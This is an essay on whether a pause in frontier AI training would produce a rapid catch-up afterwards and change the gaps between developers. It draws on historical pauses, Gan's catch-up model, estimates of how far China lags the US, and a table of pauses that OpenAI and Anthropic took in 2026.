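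Some of what looks like progress in methods may come from training runs getting larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods and compared the computing each needed. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM grew from about 6 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. When the researchers extended the trends to 10^23 operations, all the methods they considered together reduced the computing needed by a factor of more than 20,000. On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers accounted for 72% of that reduction, and a better balance between model size and amount of data accounted for most of the rest. Most of the other improvements gave a small reduction that was the same at every size, and together these came to a factor of less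 than 10, according to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

If this is right, developers have become more efficient largely by using a few known methods in ever larger runs. A ban on large runs would stop that part of algorithmic progress, so the savings during a pause would be smaller than past rates suggest. But the largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so the conclusion depends on extending the trends by a factor of 100,000. The researchers also didn't test improvements in the later stages of training. Epoch AI points out that AI systems have recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more likely explanation, and a ban on large runs wouldn't stop data from improving.

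The developer would also face an unusually large jump in scale when the ban ended. A company that normally makes its largest run five times bigger each year meets new engineering problems at 5 times the old size, and again at 25 times. After a three-year ban, it might have enough chips for a run 16 or 64 times as large, but no experience of the sizes in between. It could try the large run at once and risk an expensive failure, or do smaller runs first and recover less of the lost time.

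### Would a pause weaken its own overhang?

We have assumed so far that the ban doesn't affect how chips and methods improve. But AI companies are among the main buyers of the chips they train on, and some chips, such as Google's TPUs, have no other market. If those companies bought fewer chips, chipmakers would earn less and might develop new generations more slowly.

A fall in chip orders would reduce the compute overhang but not prevent it. Chips already in data centres generally last several years, and because the world's stock tripled in 2025, two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If sales then stayed flat, the stock would triple again within three years, and even if sales fell by half, it would double in that time.

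A ban could drive investors away much faster than researchers. Many AI start-ups spend money developing products they can't yet sell, and a ban makes it doubtful that they will ever be allowed to build them. Calling the ban temporary may not reassure investors, who know that governments often extend temporary measures. But researchers would be harder to win back, because during a ban of several years students choose other fields and experienced staff build careers elsewhere. Investors might return soon after the law changes.

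These losses would probably hurt followers more than the leader. A company with many paying customers can keep its engineers and keep buying chips, while a start-up with little revenue may have to lay off staff and give up its data centre contracts. In that case, a joint pause could increase the leader's lead.

AI systems might make up for some of the missing staff. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software), measured by value, about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much more research they get done. A ban on large training runs would still let them use the agents they already had.

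There is also strong reason to expect chip orders to stay high during a pause, because companies need chips to run existing models for customers. Most AI computing power is outside the leading AI companies, and if those companies bought fewer chips for training, other buyers might take them, especially while factories can't meet demand. These chips would not all be equally useful for training. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how much larger a training run could become.

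A limit on training compute could also push companies to look harder for efficient methods. Researchers who want a better model can now often count on having more computing next year, so they look for methods that make good use of it. Under a limit, they would have to get more from a fixed amount. Companies already have good reasons to save computing, so if they have missed any large savings, the best explanation is that they have had little reason to look for methods that help small runs but not large ones. Such methods would do little to advance the frontier after the ban, but they would reduce the computing needed to reach the old frontier, which would help followers more than the leader.

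## What happened when other technologies were paused?

In a study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for past technologies whose progress had stopped for a while and then quickly returned to its old trend. He examined several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and production over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden jumps in progress adds 21 case studies, most of which list only successive records.

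He first looked for technologies with a clear rising trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he tried to establish its cause. He counted a case as an overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a law or a war, had caused the pause, and better inputs had driven the growth afterwards. He defined inputs loosely, so engines for vehicles, steel for large structures and a society's general industrial capacity all counted. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised. Even with this generous definition, his answer to the question in the essay's title was "No".

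### The land speed record

The closest match he found to an overhang was the land speed record, the highest speed anyone has reached in a vehicle on the ground. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to more urgent work. The record rose again in 1947, but large gains began only in 1963, when a jet car first broke it. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* calculates that the record rose by 1.8 mph a year before the second jet car arrived in 1964, and by 164 mph a year from then through 1965.

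Even so, the record did not quite return to its 1920 to 1940 trend, and it soon stalled again. The pause was also unusual because the war ended in 1945, so for most of those 24 years no government was stopping anyone from building a faster car. Heninger noted that the record had little strategic or economic value, and that someone might have tried a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake. The cars are not strictly comparable either, because the engines of earlier record cars turned the wheels, while a jet car's wheels only had to roll. Partly for that reason, the 1963 record was unofficial at first. The sport's governing bodies agreed to accept jet cars in December 1964.

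The drivers' dates also give some evidence on whether a delay brings competitors closer together. Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in 1963 and held the record for about a year, according to Michigan Public (2024). Then competing jet cars built by the half-brothers Walt and Art Arfons raised it to 413 mph and, on 5 October 1964, to 434 mph. Breedlove beat them both within two weeks. The long pause changed who was competing and with what engines, but it did not bring rivals closer together, because they had been just as close before the war. In September 1938, George Eyston took the record back from John Cobb one day after losing it.

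### Cases that Heninger set aside

The graph for optical cables looked most like an overhang. Their capacity, measured as the amount of data multiplied by the distance it can travel, rose steadily, paused, then jumped back to the old trend and stayed there for at least another decade. Heninger rejected this case because the pause had a technical cause. Engineers improved the cables in generations, and most new generations needed one important change. The fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain.

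Particle accelerators had a similar history. Progress slowed whenever physicists had nearly reached the limits of one design, and it sped up when they invented another. No one in either case stopped work that could have continued, so these histories are a poor guide to the effects of a legal ban.

Prohibition is a better comparison in that respect. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. During that time, American industry became more efficient and other countries kept producing alcohol, so unused improvements could have built up. Heninger could not find comparable figures for production costs before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. This is weak evidence, though, because the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less money to spend.

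### Why bans seldom end cleanly

Heninger suggested several reasons for the lack of examples, which he called speculative. Besides the loss of investors, staff and demand for inputs, he cited politics, which he thought rarely let a ban end completely. The coalition that won the ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, and by then it only has to defend existing law against an industry with less money and influence. Germany's government, for example, announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and it became part of a permanent withdrawal from nuclear power.

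He also cited a preprint by Zach Freitas-Groff on policies that American states had decided by close referendums. About 40% of these policies were still in force a century later, some despite having lost public support. The rest, a majority, had ended within the first few decades. A ban on AI might last much longer than intended, but a government could also repeal it while a large overhang existed.

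Heninger also argued that people don't expect overhangs elsewhere. The cost of building American nuclear power stations fell in the 1960s, then rose steeply as safety rules tightened. Advocates of nuclear power say that lighter rules could cut costs by a factor of ten, to 1960s levels. If they believed in a full overhang, they would extend the old downward trend to the present and predict costs a million times lower. Heninger admitted that the trend would probably have ended anyway. It rests on only four years of data, so the advocates may simply be sensible not to extrapolate from it.

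He concluded that an overhang in AI was plausible but should not be the default expectation. He thought progress would more likely resume at its earlier rate or a slower one, if a government lifted the ban at all.

### What the survey can and cannot test

Most of the several hundred graphs have no bearing on the question. The relevant cases are technologies that an outside force stopped while their inputs kept improving, and Heninger did not count them. One partial catch-up would be a fairly high rate among four such cases, but a very low one among fifty.

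A reader of AI Impacts raised a related objection. In many technologies, progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so little accumulates when that research stops. Progress in AI might depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training large models. The land speed record is similar, since the car builders got their jet engines from an industry that had never paused. If the reader is right, most of the technologies in the survey are the wrong ones to compare with AI.

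For the question of how many developers arrive together, a larger limitation is that a graph of records or average costs has only one line for a whole technology. It can show whether progress was faster after a pause, but not how far the second developer was behind the first. Heninger therefore tested the speed claim but not the spread claim. To test the spread claim, we need dates for at least two developers both before and after a pause. Some of these dates are available for three twentieth-century restrictions.

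### Battleships under the naval treaties

At the end of the First World War, Britain had the largest navy but was nearly bankrupt. The United States was considering a fleet that would clearly surpass Britain's, and Japan was building eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018). Britain's lead in fleet size did not extend to the quality of its newest ships. It had no battleships with 16-inch guns, while the United States and Japan had started their first ones four months apart in 1917.

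The five main naval powers agreed in Washington in February 1922 to stop their naval arms race. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) forbids new capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, until 12 November 1931, with a few exceptions. It limits later ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and caps the total tonnage of each fleet at 525,000 for Britain and for the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. In London in 1930, the same powers agreed not to start building replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which reproduces that agreement, still lets France and Italy build the ships that the earlier treaty had allowed them to begin in 1927 and 1929.

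The tonnage ratios helped Japan, a follower, even without any stock of unused technology, because its richest rival had agreed to limit its own fleet. Japan's economy was 18% as large as America's, but it was allowed 60% as much tonnage. In Naval Gazing's assessment, Japan could not have kept up that proportion in an open race. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that a joint limit would shrink the American fleet as well as his own, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

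While the yards were idle, better fire control let guns hit targets at longer range, and engineers built more powerful engines. The powers could also put money into aircraft carriers, which the treaty limited but did not ban. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished capital ships into carriers. By the mid-1930s, American designers had concluded that new battleships would have to be faster, partly to keep up with those carriers, according to The National Interest's *The 7-Nation Battleship Arms Race Ended by World War II*.

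Other inputs got worse. The long break did "terrible damage" to the private British companies that built battleships, according to Naval Gazing. David Beatty, one of Britain's delegates, had wanted to keep building slowly to prevent this, but he lost the argument. The US Navy's New York yard had to lengthen and strengthen its building ways before it could start its next battleship, the North Carolina, according to the museum that now preserves the ship.

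The table shows when each power laid down its new battleships, meaning when it formally began building them. *The Treaty Battleships*, a hobbyist's essay, gives most of the years. The table leaves out the smaller ships that Germany and France had begun earlier, which that essay does not class as battleships.

| Power | First new battleships | Construction began | Others begun by the end of 1938 |
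|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Littorio, Vittorio Veneto | October 1934 | Two in 1938 |
| Germany | Scharnhorst, Gneisenau | 1935 | Two in 1936 |
| France | Richelieu | October 1935 | One in 1936 |
| Britain | King George V, Prince of Wales | 1 January 1937 | Three by July 1937 |
| United States | North Carolina | 27 October 1937 | One in June 1938 |
| Japan | Yamato | 4 November 1937 | One in March 1938 |
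| Soviet Union | Sovetsky Soyuz | July 1938 | One in October 1938 |

At first sight, this strongly supports the spread claim. The treaties expired on 31 December 1936, and Britain started building two battleships the next day, "at the earliest possible moment", as the Evening Post's *Two New Battleships* (1937) reported. The three largest naval powers all began building battleships within ten months, and the American and Japanese start dates are eight days apart.

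But these powers had not been far apart before the treaties, as the four-month difference in 1917 shows. Completion dates suggest the same. Japan completed its first 16-inch battleship in 1920, and the United States completed its own eight months later, in 1921. After the 15-year pause, Britain's new ship entered service in December 1940, America's in April 1941 and Japan's in December 1941. The three dates span a year, and the gap between Japan and the United States was again eight months.

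The close starting dates also have a simpler explanation than accumulated technology, which is that the powers had agreed on when they could start. The Washington treaty's building timetables, in a copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, have Britain and the United States each starting two new ships in 1931, two in 1932 and one in 1933. Rivals waiting for the same expiry date will probably start at about the same time whether or not their inputs have improved.

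The ships they started were unequal, however. A new treaty in 1936 limited guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the Washington treaty failed to agree by 1 April 1937. Britain had already chosen 14-inch guns for the two ships it began in January 1937. Japan did not agree, so the United States, which started later, could use 16-inch guns. Japan, having left the treaties, gave the Yamato 18.1-inch guns and a displacement of about 64,000 tons. Naval Gazing's *The King George V class* notes that Britain, the first of the three to restart, ended up with the smallest guns on any battleship built after the treaty.

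The smaller powers provide better evidence that a pause can help followers. Italy began its new battleships 26 months before Britain did because it was exempt from the rules that held Britain back. France had the same exemption. Germany had not signed the Washington treaty, since the Treaty of Versailles had disarmed it. All three countries gained time on the leaders, as followers do under a ceiling, and would have done so even if no technology had improved.

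Evidence for the speed claim is mixed. Britain began five battleships in 1937, compared with the one planned for that year in the Washington timetable. Navy General Board, a naval history site, reports a British schedule from January 1936 for ten ships by 1940–41. This was a burst of building, but Britain only partly caught up, because the original timetable would have let it begin eleven ships by the end of 1937.

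Battleships did not suddenly jump in size after the pause. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain began in 1905, displaced about 18,000 tons. In 1920 the United States began an earlier North Carolina of 43,200 tons, which it scrapped unfinished under the treaty, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS North Carolina (BB-52), 1919 Program*. The largest battleships had grown 2.4-fold in 14 years. The Yamato, begun almost 18 years later, was only about 1.5 times as large as the 1920 ship. The second North Carolina, which stayed within the treaty limit, was officially 8,200 tons lighter than the first.

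Readers of Heninger's essay suggested adding the naval treaties as a case, and one pointed to the huge growth of the American carrier fleet during the Second World War. Heninger then found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States, and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The blogger who writes Naval Gazing persuaded him not to trust the figures, because they mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and some appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten.

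Heninger also doubted that better figures would settle much, because an industrial country's naval tonnage depends mainly on the international situation. The same objection applies to the starting dates. Germany was rearming and Japan invaded China in 1937, so a shared fear of war would have led every naval power to start building at about the same time even without a treaty.

### The nuclear test moratorium

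The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union carried out the last test on 3 November, and none of the three tested again for almost 34 months. They had publicly promised not to test, but no treaty bound them. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first.

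The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, the Soviet Union in August 1949 and Britain in October 1952. The United States tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful design, in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so three years later. The Soviet lag had therefore fallen from 49 months to 36 before anyone agreed to a pause.

Weapons designers kept working during the moratorium. They had faster computers for their calculations, and military engineers were developing missiles that needed lighter warheads. The Los Alamos laboratory in the United States also ran experiments with almost no nuclear yield to check that weapons would not explode by accident. This work could build up a fairly pure overhang of designs that existed on paper and lacked only a full test.

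The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed on 15 September. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests that year, including a 50-megaton explosion on 30 October that remains the largest ever. In 1962 both countries tested more than they had in 1958, before the pause. The United States carried out 96 tests, up from 77, and the Soviet Union carried out 79, up from 34.

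These numbers only partly support the speed claim. Test counts measure how hard the laboratories were working, and a laboratory could double its tests without doubling its progress. Both years were also unusual. In 1958 the powers hurried to finish tests before the moratorium. In 1962 there was the Cuban missile crisis, and negotiations for a permanent ban continued. The two governments agreed to ban atmospheric tests in 1963, so any laboratory that expected such a deal had good reason to hurry again.

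The Soviet government chose when to restart testing, and the American government responded with its own restart 14 days later. The interval measures how quickly the United States could prepare an underground explosion in Nevada once it had decided to. Both countries had been able to test for years, so this was not a near-simultaneous arrival at a new capability, even though the restarts were closer together than the battleship dates.

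Preparation gave the Soviet Union an advantage. It had planned its test series in secret and began with large explosions in the atmosphere. The United States did not begin its own atmospheric series until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet restart. Although the two rivals were well matched and had paused together, the gap between their atmospheric tests was longer than the official resumption dates suggest, because only the Soviet Union had prepared.

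France was outside the moratorium and tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. The French prime minister, Félix Gaillard, had ordered the test in April 1958, before the moratorium began, and had set it for early 1960. The leading nuclear powers' pause therefore cannot explain the date of the French test.

France did get 34 months in which the leaders ran no full tests, but it was too far behind to catch up in that time. It tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, almost 16 years after the United States. The French tests mattered more because the Soviet government complained that a Western ally was testing while the Soviet Union was not, and used this to help justify its own return to testing.

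### Recombinant DNA and the race to make insulin

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed that bacteria would copy such DNA as they multiplied. Other biologists quickly saw that bacteria might spread dangerous genes. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers everywhere to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments.

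The committee asked researchers to stop giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and to stop inserting DNA from animal viruses. It only advised them to think carefully before inserting other animal genes. These requests were narrower than the temporary ban on all recombinant DNA experiments that Heninger describes. The Academy had no power to enforce them, but researchers complied.

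The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California replaced it with strict guidelines, which still prohibited some experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its own guidelines in June 1976 and required researchers it funded to follow them. Heninger cites the case as an example of a ban that only partly ended. Regulators have since relaxed some guidelines, but the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974.

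Several groups then competed to make insulin in bacteria. People with diabetes were using insulin from pigs and cattle, so a company that produced the human version would have a large market. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976 and worked with scientists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles. A second group worked at Boyer's university, and Walter Gilbert led a third at Harvard.

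The results came close together. In May 1977, the San Francisco group announced that it had put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. By the summer of 1978, Gilbert's group had bacteria making rat proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin. In September 1978, Genentech and City of Hope announced that they had made human insulin with bacteria. The San Francisco group isolated the natural human gene the following year.

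Since 1974, scientists had learned to build short genes chemically, and in 1977 two groups, one of them Gilbert's, published fast ways to read DNA. But nearly all of this progress came after the moratorium, once research had resumed. The seven-month pause was too short for much to accumulate. Nobody had been racing to make insulin in bacteria before the pause, so there is no earlier lag to compare with the one in 1978.

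The guidelines had a much clearer effect on the race than the moratorium did, and they affected the groups unequally. Work with natural human genes required a laboratory of the highest security, which few universities had. Gilbert's group took its human insulin project to a British military laboratory at Porton Down in 1978, where contamination led it to isolate rat insulin again. The city of Cambridge, where Harvard is, had already halted the more hazardous experiments from July 1976 to February 1977. The San Francisco group had to destroy some of its first results because it had used a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet approved.

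Genentech and City of Hope avoided most of these delays by building the human gene from chemicals, a method the strictest rules did not cover. As a private company, Genentech was also not legally required to follow the guidelines. Boyer had been one of the leaders in 1973, and his company won in 1978. The restrictions may well have lengthened his lead over Harvard, since they delayed his rivals but left his own method largely unrestricted.

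### How the cases score

Under each of the three restrictions, one developer went ahead while the rules held others back: Italy in 1934, France in 1960 and Genentech in 1978. Exemptions had a more visible effect than improving inputs did, so a legislator who wants to preserve the order of developers should look closely at them. Whether an exemption narrows the gap between developers depends on who receives it. Italy and France were followers, while Genentech had one of the original leaders behind it.

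None of the cases is a clean test. In the table, a score of "partly" on speed means that some measure rose faster after the pause, but another cause or measure casts doubt on it. The spread column compares the lag before and after the pause where the dates allow.

| Case | Was progress faster afterwards? | Did the pause bring rivals closer? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record, 1939–1963 | Yes, for two years, but short of the old trend | No; rivals were already a day apart in 1938 | Little interest in the record after the war; cars that no longer had to drive their wheels |
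| Prohibition, 1920–1933 | No sign of it, but no cost data | Unknown | The Depression |
| Battleships, 1922–1936 | Partly: more ships at once, but no catch-up in size | Not among the three leaders; yes for exempt followers | A shared expiry date and the approach of war |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Partly: more tests, with an unclear gain in capability | No; France remained far behind | Cold War crises, secret preparation and an earlier French decision |
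| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Unknown; there was hardly any earlier trend | Unknown; there was no earlier insulin race | A large market, new methods and guidelines that affected groups unequally |

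## What happens to a leading developer's advantage if it slows down alone?

The naval treaties and the test moratorium restrained several rivals at once. Suppose instead that company A, six months ahead of B, pauses alone for a year while B continues. Opponents of such a pause often warn that A will lose its lead and that it will progress dangerously fast once it restarts. The more one of these warnings comes true, the less reason there is to worry about the other.

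The same pause can't both produce a full overhang and make A lose its lead permanently. If A jumps back to its old curve when it restarts, the overhang is as large as it could be. B passes A in month 6, but A is six months ahead again on the day the pause ends. If A instead resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, there is no burst of progress, and A loses a month of lead for each month of pause. It restarts six months behind B and stays there.

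Gan's formula for a pause gives a result in between. If research capacity doubles every year at both companies and B does all its own research, B still takes the lead in month 6. A restarts in month 12 with twice the capacity it had when it stopped, and retakes the lead in about month 21. As in the earlier example, the 12-month pause delays a milestone due in month 18 by about five months, so A reaches it less than a month before B. Most of that delay disappears for later milestones, and one due in month 60 arrives only about two weeks late.

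Opponents can still object that a temporary loss is bad enough. B leads for 15 months, and if a dangerous capability can be reached in that time, B will reach it first. A might also lose customers meanwhile and have less money for chips, which would make its burst of progress smaller and its recovery slower.

### Why a follower slows down as it catches up

That calculation leaves out what B learns from A. Diffusion is a follower's gains from the leader's ideas, outputs, people or leaked models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds it to the follower's own work:

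follower's speed = own research + δ × capability gap.

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6% in Gan's calibration. The follower's own research speeds up as it buys more computing power and as its AI systems become more useful to its researchers. Diffusion slows as the gap closes and stops when the follower catches up, because there is nothing left to copy.

If we hold the follower's own research constant, the time it needs to catch a leader that has halted is

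catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day the leader halts. For a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, u is about 3.9. It closes roughly two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the remaining third. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests.

In the full model, where the follower's own research accelerates, diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at the start. Gan calculated this share as the amount of diffusion that would make a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time, so it is not a measurement of copying. Both inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them as judgments. In the simpler version, with the same catch-up time, the share would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month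 lag.

The assumed catch-up time also implies a very weak follower. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's speed, which the leader could match with 1.7% of its computing power. Gan also tests stronger followers, each six months behind when the leader halts.

| Follower's own research speed (leader = 1) | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
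|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 |
| 0.71 | None | 6.0 |
| 1.00 | None | 4.4 |

The follower in the last row has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing. It needs less than six months to make the same progress the leader made because it has more computing power now than the leader had then.

A leader can recover from a very long pause only if its follower is slow at research when it has no one to copy. In one of Gan's cases, the leader halts for 36 months while the calibrated follower continues. The follower passes the leader after a year, but then has nobody to learn from. The leader restarts with a much larger stock of chips and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. By the same equations, a follower with a third of the leader's research speed would get there in about month 35,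 even if it never copied anything.

A leader that slows down is in a safer position than one that stops. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes the leader as long as the leader progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. Against the calibrated follower, this takes only 0.86% of the leader's computing power, compared with the 50% it normally uses to make its systems more capable. If the leader devotes only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. A leader just above the minimum stays ahead, but the gap nearly closes, leaving it very little time to react if something goes wrong.

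### How far behind is China?

Some American companies and officials fear that a country that slows down alone would lose the lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examined this fear in 2026 and estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely.

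The estimate of the present lag comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by public release. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, it estimated that this advantage would produce a lead of about 13 months without close following. It then used experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek to estimate that distillation reduces this lead by about 6.5 months.

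ChinaTalk thinks followers gain somewhat more than that. It calls the whole effect "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. For instance, a company that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks far more cheaply, and it also learns which research ideas worked. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to follow and slow down as well. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on American developers' inputs to erase a good part of their lead, but probably not all of it.

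One objection is that Chinese developers may use their computing power better. ChinaTalk doubts this, since companies with more computing power can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too. A more serious problem is that an advantage in computing power is hard to convert into a lead in months. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report* found, a sixteenfold advantage equals about 21 months of growth, while the Institute for Progress's figure is 13 months. Neither figure is obviously right, because a company's progress depends on much more than the size of its largest run.

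New defences may also be reducing the value of distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its own have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect programming work, because the customer can still see each edit the model makes and each test it runs. In September Anthropic disclosed that Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges in a campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

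If the defences hold, they will help the leader but weaken ChinaTalk's argument, because a follower that can't copy falls further behind but also no longer slows down when the leader does. In Gan's model, the leader still gains on balance, since halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

The measured lag depends a good deal on the test. Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Beijing company Moonshot, came out 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Taken at face value, its benchmark scores suggested that it had caught up, but scaling01 did not accept that conclusion. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cites a joint American and British government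 assessment that K3 was closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. Kyle Chan, testifying to a congressional committee in April 2026, said only that China's best models lagged by "several months or more", which is probably as precise as the evidence allows.

Estimates of what copying is worth differ even more, though they don't measure the same thing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which smuggled chips and stolen techniques keep the gap at one to two years instead of four to five. Copying is then worth about three years, while the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation is worth six and a half months. The longer figure includes smuggled chips and covers the decade that China expects to need to catch up in chipmaking.

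### What is a lead in computing power worth?

A country might lose its lead in AI capability and still have more computing power than its rival. Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that computing power is the more important American advantage. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a lead of several years, while its lead in research is only a few months.

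He expects the larger stock of computing power to help in two ways. First, a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could match the Chinese company's pace with a fraction of its own chips and devote the rest to safety and security. Second, if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many of them as China, in the economy or in the armed forces. If China put half its computing power into research and an American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else.

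Parrack's 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, so he and Gan convert computing power into research speed in nearly the same way. Gan's results therefore give rough catch-up times for China, still assuming a lag of six months.

| Comparison | American advantage in computing | Chinese research speed (American = 1) | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top companies together, from ChinaTalk | 16 times | 0.25 | About 9.5 |
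| Whole countries, from Parrack | 9 times | 0.33 | About 8.5 |
| One leading company each, from Parrack | 3.5 times | 0.53 | About 7 |

All three times are shorter than Gan's 12 months, because China has far more than 1.7% of America's computing power. They depend on Gan's other assumptions, so they are not forecasts. But if these estimates of computing power are right, a leader that halts can't count on being safe for a full year.

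They also raise the minimum effort for a leader that only slows down. If both companies normally use half their computing power for research, an American company with a 3.5-fold advantage has to keep using about a seventh of its total for research to match its Chinese rival. That is far more than 0.86%, but the company could still move most of its research computers to other work.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States couldn't. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that pooling matters because American chips are spread over many companies, and what counts is how much computing power one project can use. It puts Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. In the scenario it defends, China combines 10% of the world's total in a single national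 project, which would then have at least as much as OpenAI. A ninefold national advantage would be of limited use to an American developer facing a rival of its own size.

He also asks what would happen if American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China failed. The nine-to-one ratio could then shrink during the slowdown. According to McGuire, the White House said that Moonshot had already trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* also treats computing power as the most important ingredient and urges the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up. However, Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and would benefit from tighter controls.

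Theft is the hardest case for all of these estimates. Parrack concedes that the American lead is largely illusory if a rival can gain most of it overnight by stealing a finished model. Gan's equation allows only for gradual diffusion, so its catch-up times don't apply to theft. Parrack counts the risk of theft as a reason to slow down, because American companies are not on course to protect their models against a hostile state and need time to do it. This argument is persuasive only if a company that slows down spends the time on security.

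### The companies that slowed down in 2026

A company has closer rivals than a country does. The American leaders have similar amounts of computing power, so a company that stops is nearer to the bottom of Gan's table of followers than the top. If it leads an equal rival by one month, its lead lasts about one month after it stops. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 for an international way to slow development. They said that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

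OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work that year. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The tasks and their supporting software are called training environments.

| Period in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month |
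| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than the two-week pause |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |

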